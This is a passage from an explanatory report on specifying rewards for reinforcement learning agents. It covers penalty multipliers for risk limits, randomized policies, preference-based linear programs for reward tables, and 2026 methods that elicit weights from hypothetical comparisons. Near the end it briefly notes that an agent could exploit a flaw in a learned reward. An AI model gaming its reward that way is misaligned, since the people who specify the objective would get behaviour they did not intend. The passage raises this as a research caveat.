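The middle route is the best one that meets the limit. Moving from the short route to the middle one lowers the return by 0.8 and the risk by 4 percentage points, so it is worthwhile if λ exceeds 0.8/0.04 = 20. Moving from the middle route to the long one lowers the return by another 1.2 and the risk by 1 point, so it is worthwhile only if λ exceeds 1.2/0.01 = 120. Any penalty between 20 and 120 therefore produces the right policy. With the guess of 9.9, the robot takes the short route, which has five times the permitted risk.

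The right range depends on the rest of the table. If the designer doubles the step penalty to −0.2, the range becomes 40 to 240, so a penalty of 30, which would have worked before, now fails. The 1% limit needs no change.

#### When the best policy is random

Suppose building work closes the middle route. With λ below 2/0.05 = 40, the robot always takes the short route and breaks the limit. Above 40, it always takes the long route, for a return of 7.6. A better policy chooses the short route at random in one run out of five. The risk is then 0.2 × 5% = 1%, and the average return is 8.0.

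No penalty makes the robot prefer this policy. At the threshold penalty, every mixture ties, as in the earlier example with a 10% risk. Csaba Szepesvári explains the general reason in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020). An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal deterministic policy, but in some constrained tasks every deterministic policy is worse than some randomized one. So writing the correct multiplier into the table isn't enough to make the robot choose this policy.

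Szepesvári points out that randomness makes it hard to explain decisions or hold anyone accountable for them. In the example, the 1% is an average, and the people nearby face a 5% risk whenever the robot takes the short route. But if the designer rules out randomness, even checking whether any policy meets the limits becomes NP-hard.

#### Letting the multiplier adjust itself

Instead of guessing λ, an algorithm can adjust it after each batch of runs:

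new λ = old λ + η × (measured cost − d), or 0 if that is negative

The step size η (eta) sets how fast the penalty λ changes. λ rises while the robot breaks the limit and falls while the robot stays below it. In the two-route example, using each route's expected cost, λ rises by 0.04η after a run on the short route and falls by 0.01η after a run on the long one. Near λ = 40, the robot alternates between the routes, and λ falls in about four runs for every run in which it rises. The robot therefore takes the short route about a fifth of the time, which is the mixture it needs.

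In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) use this alternation on purpose. In their example, a robot moves between three rooms. From the central room it has to move to one of the two side rooms, and from a side room it can stay or return to the centre. It should spend at least a third of its time in each side room and otherwise as much time as possible in the centre.

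No fixed rewards for being in each room lead the robot to do this. If the centre has the highest reward, the robot spends half its time there and too little in at least one side room. If a side room has the highest reward, the robot stays there forever. If all three rewards are equal, every policy earns the same reward. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability solves the task.

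Their remedy is to make the multipliers part of the state. During training, the agent learns what to do for every combination of multipliers. In operation, the multipliers keep changing to track how far the robot has fallen behind in each room. They prove that if some policy meets the limits with a margin, and a few technical conditions hold, the long-run averages meet every limit and the average reward is close to the best possible.

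In a larger test, the robot had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements. However, the designer can't stop updating the multipliers at the end of training and keep the last policy, because that policy alone may not meet the requirements.

Adjusting the multiplier can also make learning unstable. *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (2021) describes multipliers that overshoot and then oscillate. The policy can also violate the limit many times during training before the multiplier is high enough.

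The multiplier can stay finite. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) proves an upper bound on it using any policy that stays strictly below the limit. The bound is the difference between the best return within the limit and that policy's return, divided by the policy's margin below the limit. In the two-route example, this gives (8.0 − 7.6)/0.01 = 40, exactly the multiplier needed. The bound doesn't apply to a limit of zero, because no policy can have a margin below it, but the earlier results on sufficient finite penalties cover that case.

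### Calculating a table from a list of preferences

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) start with the designer stating the desired behaviour directly, by listing acceptable policies, ranking policies or ranking individual runs. They then use a linear program to search for a reward table that fits that statement.

The program uses the same weighted sum as the proof by Skalse and colleagues, with ρ(s, a) for a policy's discounted visit counts. For every acceptable policy g and every unacceptable policy f, the table R has to satisfy

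Σ ρ_g(s, a) × R(s, a) ≥ Σ ρ_f(s, a) × R(s, a) + ε

In the standard version, all the acceptable policies must also have equal returns. The program maximizes the margin ε. If the largest margin is above zero, the resulting table is valid; otherwise, no valid table exists.

The program needs to check only the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state, even though the total number of unacceptable policies can be enormous. Any policy can be turned into the optimal one through a series of improvements, each in a single state. A series that starts from an unacceptable policy must pass through one of these neighbours before it reaches an acceptable policy. So if the acceptable policies outperform all their unacceptable neighbours, they also outperform every other unacceptable policy.

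Sowerby and colleagues use a similar calculation for a single target policy. Listing several policies lets the designer accept more than one way of doing the task.

#### A table for the nine-cell grid

Ranking runs is simpler. Let G, s, b and F be the rewards for the goal, an ordinary cell, the charger and the forbidden cell, with γ = 0.95. Suppose the designer prefers going round by the middle row to making a charging stop, and prefers the charging stop to crossing the forbidden cell. Using the three runs from the beginning of the report, these preferences become

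0.084G − 0.769s − 0.903b ≥ ε

3.622s + 0.903b − 0.176G − F ≥ ε

The original table satisfies both, with margins of about 0.46 and 8.33. But if every reward has to lie between −1 and +1, the table with the largest margin is quite different:

| Preferences stated | Goal | Ordinary | Charging | Forbidden | Best policy from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle row over charging stop over crossing | +1 | +0.24 | −1 | −1 | Wander forever |
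| The same, and middle row over wandering forever | +1 | +0.02 | −0.46 | −1 | Go to the goal by the middle row |

The first table ranks all three runs correctly but is useless because the designer's preferences didn't cover wandering, so the linear program could return a positive step reward. Adding a comparison that covers wandering fixes the table. A linear program guarantees only the preferences it is given, so a short list can leave as many loopholes as a hand-written table. Listing the acceptable policies avoids this, because the program must then find rewards that make them better than every other policy.

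#### A task no table can express

For some tasks, the program correctly reports that no table exists. Abel and colleagues give an example with two states and two actions, in which the agent has to take each action in exactly one state. The same problem arises if a robot passes two chargers on its way and has to use exactly one, no matter which.

Suppose the state is only the robot's position and charging takes as long as passing by. At the second charger, passing must be worth more than charging, so that using only the first charger beats using both. But charging there must also be worth more than passing, so that using only the second charger beats using neither. No rewards can satisfy both conditions, even if each charger has its own entry in the reward table.

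The right choice at the second charger depends on what happened at the first, which the state doesn't record. Adding to the state whether the robot has already charged makes the task possible, which no choice of discount factor can do.

Requiring the robot to charge at least once is a milder case. It may use either charger alone or both. If the rewards must make these three policies equally good, they also make using neither charger equally good. If the three may differ in value, a bonus at each charger ranks them all above using neither, but the robot then does best by using both.

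Abel and colleagues also give a task that is easy to state, which is to pick any one direction and always move that way. No table indexed by position can make the four policies that do this better than all others. In nearly every setting they tested with small random environments, they found sampled tasks that no table could express. Tables could express fewer tasks as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. The sampled tasks were randomly chosen sets of policies, so the results don't show how often tables can't express tasks that people care about.

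*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that no fixed reward function can capture a wider class of goals that includes constrained tasks. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues) sets out the conditions a goal must meet for a reward to express it.

#### How useful are the calculated tables?

Abel and colleagues tested a calculated reward table in Russell and Norvig's grid, with moves that slipped 35% of the time. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious and relied on slips to get past the fire. Q-learning soon found one of them using the calculated table, but with the usual rewards of +1 and −1 it only ended close to them. The comparison gives the calculated table an advantage, because the designer had to know the right policies to produce it.

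Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a valid reward table in each of two environments but no single table that works in both. Their method can check whether such a shared table exists for a finite set of environments. They also show that a version of the problem becomes NP-hard when the entries must come from a fixed set of values, so the designer's habit of using round numbers makes the calculation harder.

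### Asking about hypothetical runs

Two methods from 2026 ask for less technical knowledge. The designer compares runs that nobody has carried out, and the answers determine the weights.

#### From objectives to weights

The framework that Shi and Knox published in August 2026 has three steps. The designer first lists objectives and asks why each one matters. For a car, avoiding traffic and avoiding construction are both ways of saving time. The designer then chooses something measurable for each remaining objective, such as trip time in seconds.

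The next step removes unnecessary measurements. The designer draws a graph showing which quantities cause which others and specifies the resources needed to measure each one. A quantity is covered if the designer measures it or if all its direct causes are covered. Finding the set of measurements that covers every quantity with the fewest resources is equivalent to a standard network problem, which computers solve quickly.

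Shi and Knox expect this step to reduce double counting, but the lowest-cost set can still count something twice. Suppose collisions and wear both cause repair bills, and the designer wants to cover collisions and bills. Measuring collisions has a cost of 1, bills 2 and wear 3. The lowest-cost set is collisions and bills, with a total of 3, even though the bills already include damage from collisions. The designer then has to choose weights that correct for the overlap.

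In the last step, the designer compares pairs of hypothetical outcomes. Each answer rules out part of the range of possible weights, and the method picks questions that cut the remaining range roughly in half. If a robot's outcomes differ only in the number of steps and the number of entries into a forbidden cell, a question might ask whether the designer would rather have 64 extra steps or one entry. If one entry is as bad as somewhere between 0 and 128 extra steps, seven answers narrow the figure to within one step. The original nine-cell table treats one entry as equivalent to 99 extra steps.

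With more outcomes, the number of questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights times a logarithm that depends on the required precision. Each answer permanently rules out some weights, so one mistaken answer can exclude the right ones. The resulting weights also determine choices between gambles, although none of the questions involves risk.

Shi and Knox report no experiments, so it remains unknown whether people can complete the steps or whether the resulting rewards train better agents.

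#### Rewards without environment sampling

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill presented and tested a related method called EARS in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (September 2026). EARS produces the reward without running a policy, which matters when trial runs are slow or dangerous.

Two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, first hold a structured conversation. They agree on a small set of features, write each as a short program and guess the range of totals it could reach over a run. EARS then invents runs by picking totals at random within these ranges, though many of these runs would be physically impossible. It pairs runs that differ in at most two features, which makes them easier to compare. It requests comparisons for the pairs whose ranking varies most across the remaining candidate weights, and fits the weights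 to the answers.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on pandemic restrictions, insulin doses and traffic control, with two hidden reward functions for each. They used the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient described earlier as the measure, calculated on 500 real runs. In the version closest to practical use, a language model made the comparisons after reading a description of the objectives that a careful person might write. They compared EARS with a language model that wrote the reward function directly from the same description.

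For one of the insulin rewards, EARS scored 0.85 and direct prompting scored 0.27. If there are no ties, EARS ordered about 92% of pairs of runs correctly, compared with about 64% for direct prompting. Direct prompting did no better with a much more detailed description, scoring 0.21. For one of the traffic rewards, direct prompting already did well, and EARS added little (0.95 against 0.94). For the other traffic reward, EARS scored close to zero and direct prompting scored 0.27. These scores are averages of only three repetitions.

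In another set of tests, hidden reward functions supplied the answers. EARS did at least as well with invented runs as other methods did with real ones. But the hidden functions could not score invented runs directly, so the researchers fitted a substitute judge to the ranking of the same 500 runs that they used for evaluation. This overlap may have made the results look better than they would with an independent judge.

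No people answered the comparisons, and it is an open question whether people can judge impossible runs sensibly. The researchers also didn't train agents on the finished rewards, because training took too much computation. The 500 runs came from agents trained on the hidden reward, so they are unlikely to include the tricks an agent would learn from a flaw in the new reward. A reward with a high score ranks ordinary runs well, but an agent might still be able to exploit it.

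### What the designer still has to choose

With all of these methods, a person still has to supply the objective by deciding whether a charger belongs above an ordinary cell, which policies are acceptable, or whether one entry into a flower bed is worse than 64 steps. If nobody thinks of the sleeping dog, it will be missing from the tiers, limits and questions. Inverse reward design can make a robot cautious about such omissions, but it can't supply the missing preferences.

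The methods do make some choices easier to discuss. In the two-route example, a multiplier of 40 means that each percentage point of risk is worth 0.4 of return, or four steps, so tightening the limit from 1% to zero would lengthen the average run by four steps. If asked, the people who share the building with the robot can say whether that is a fair exchange, which would be hard to judge from a −10 in a table.
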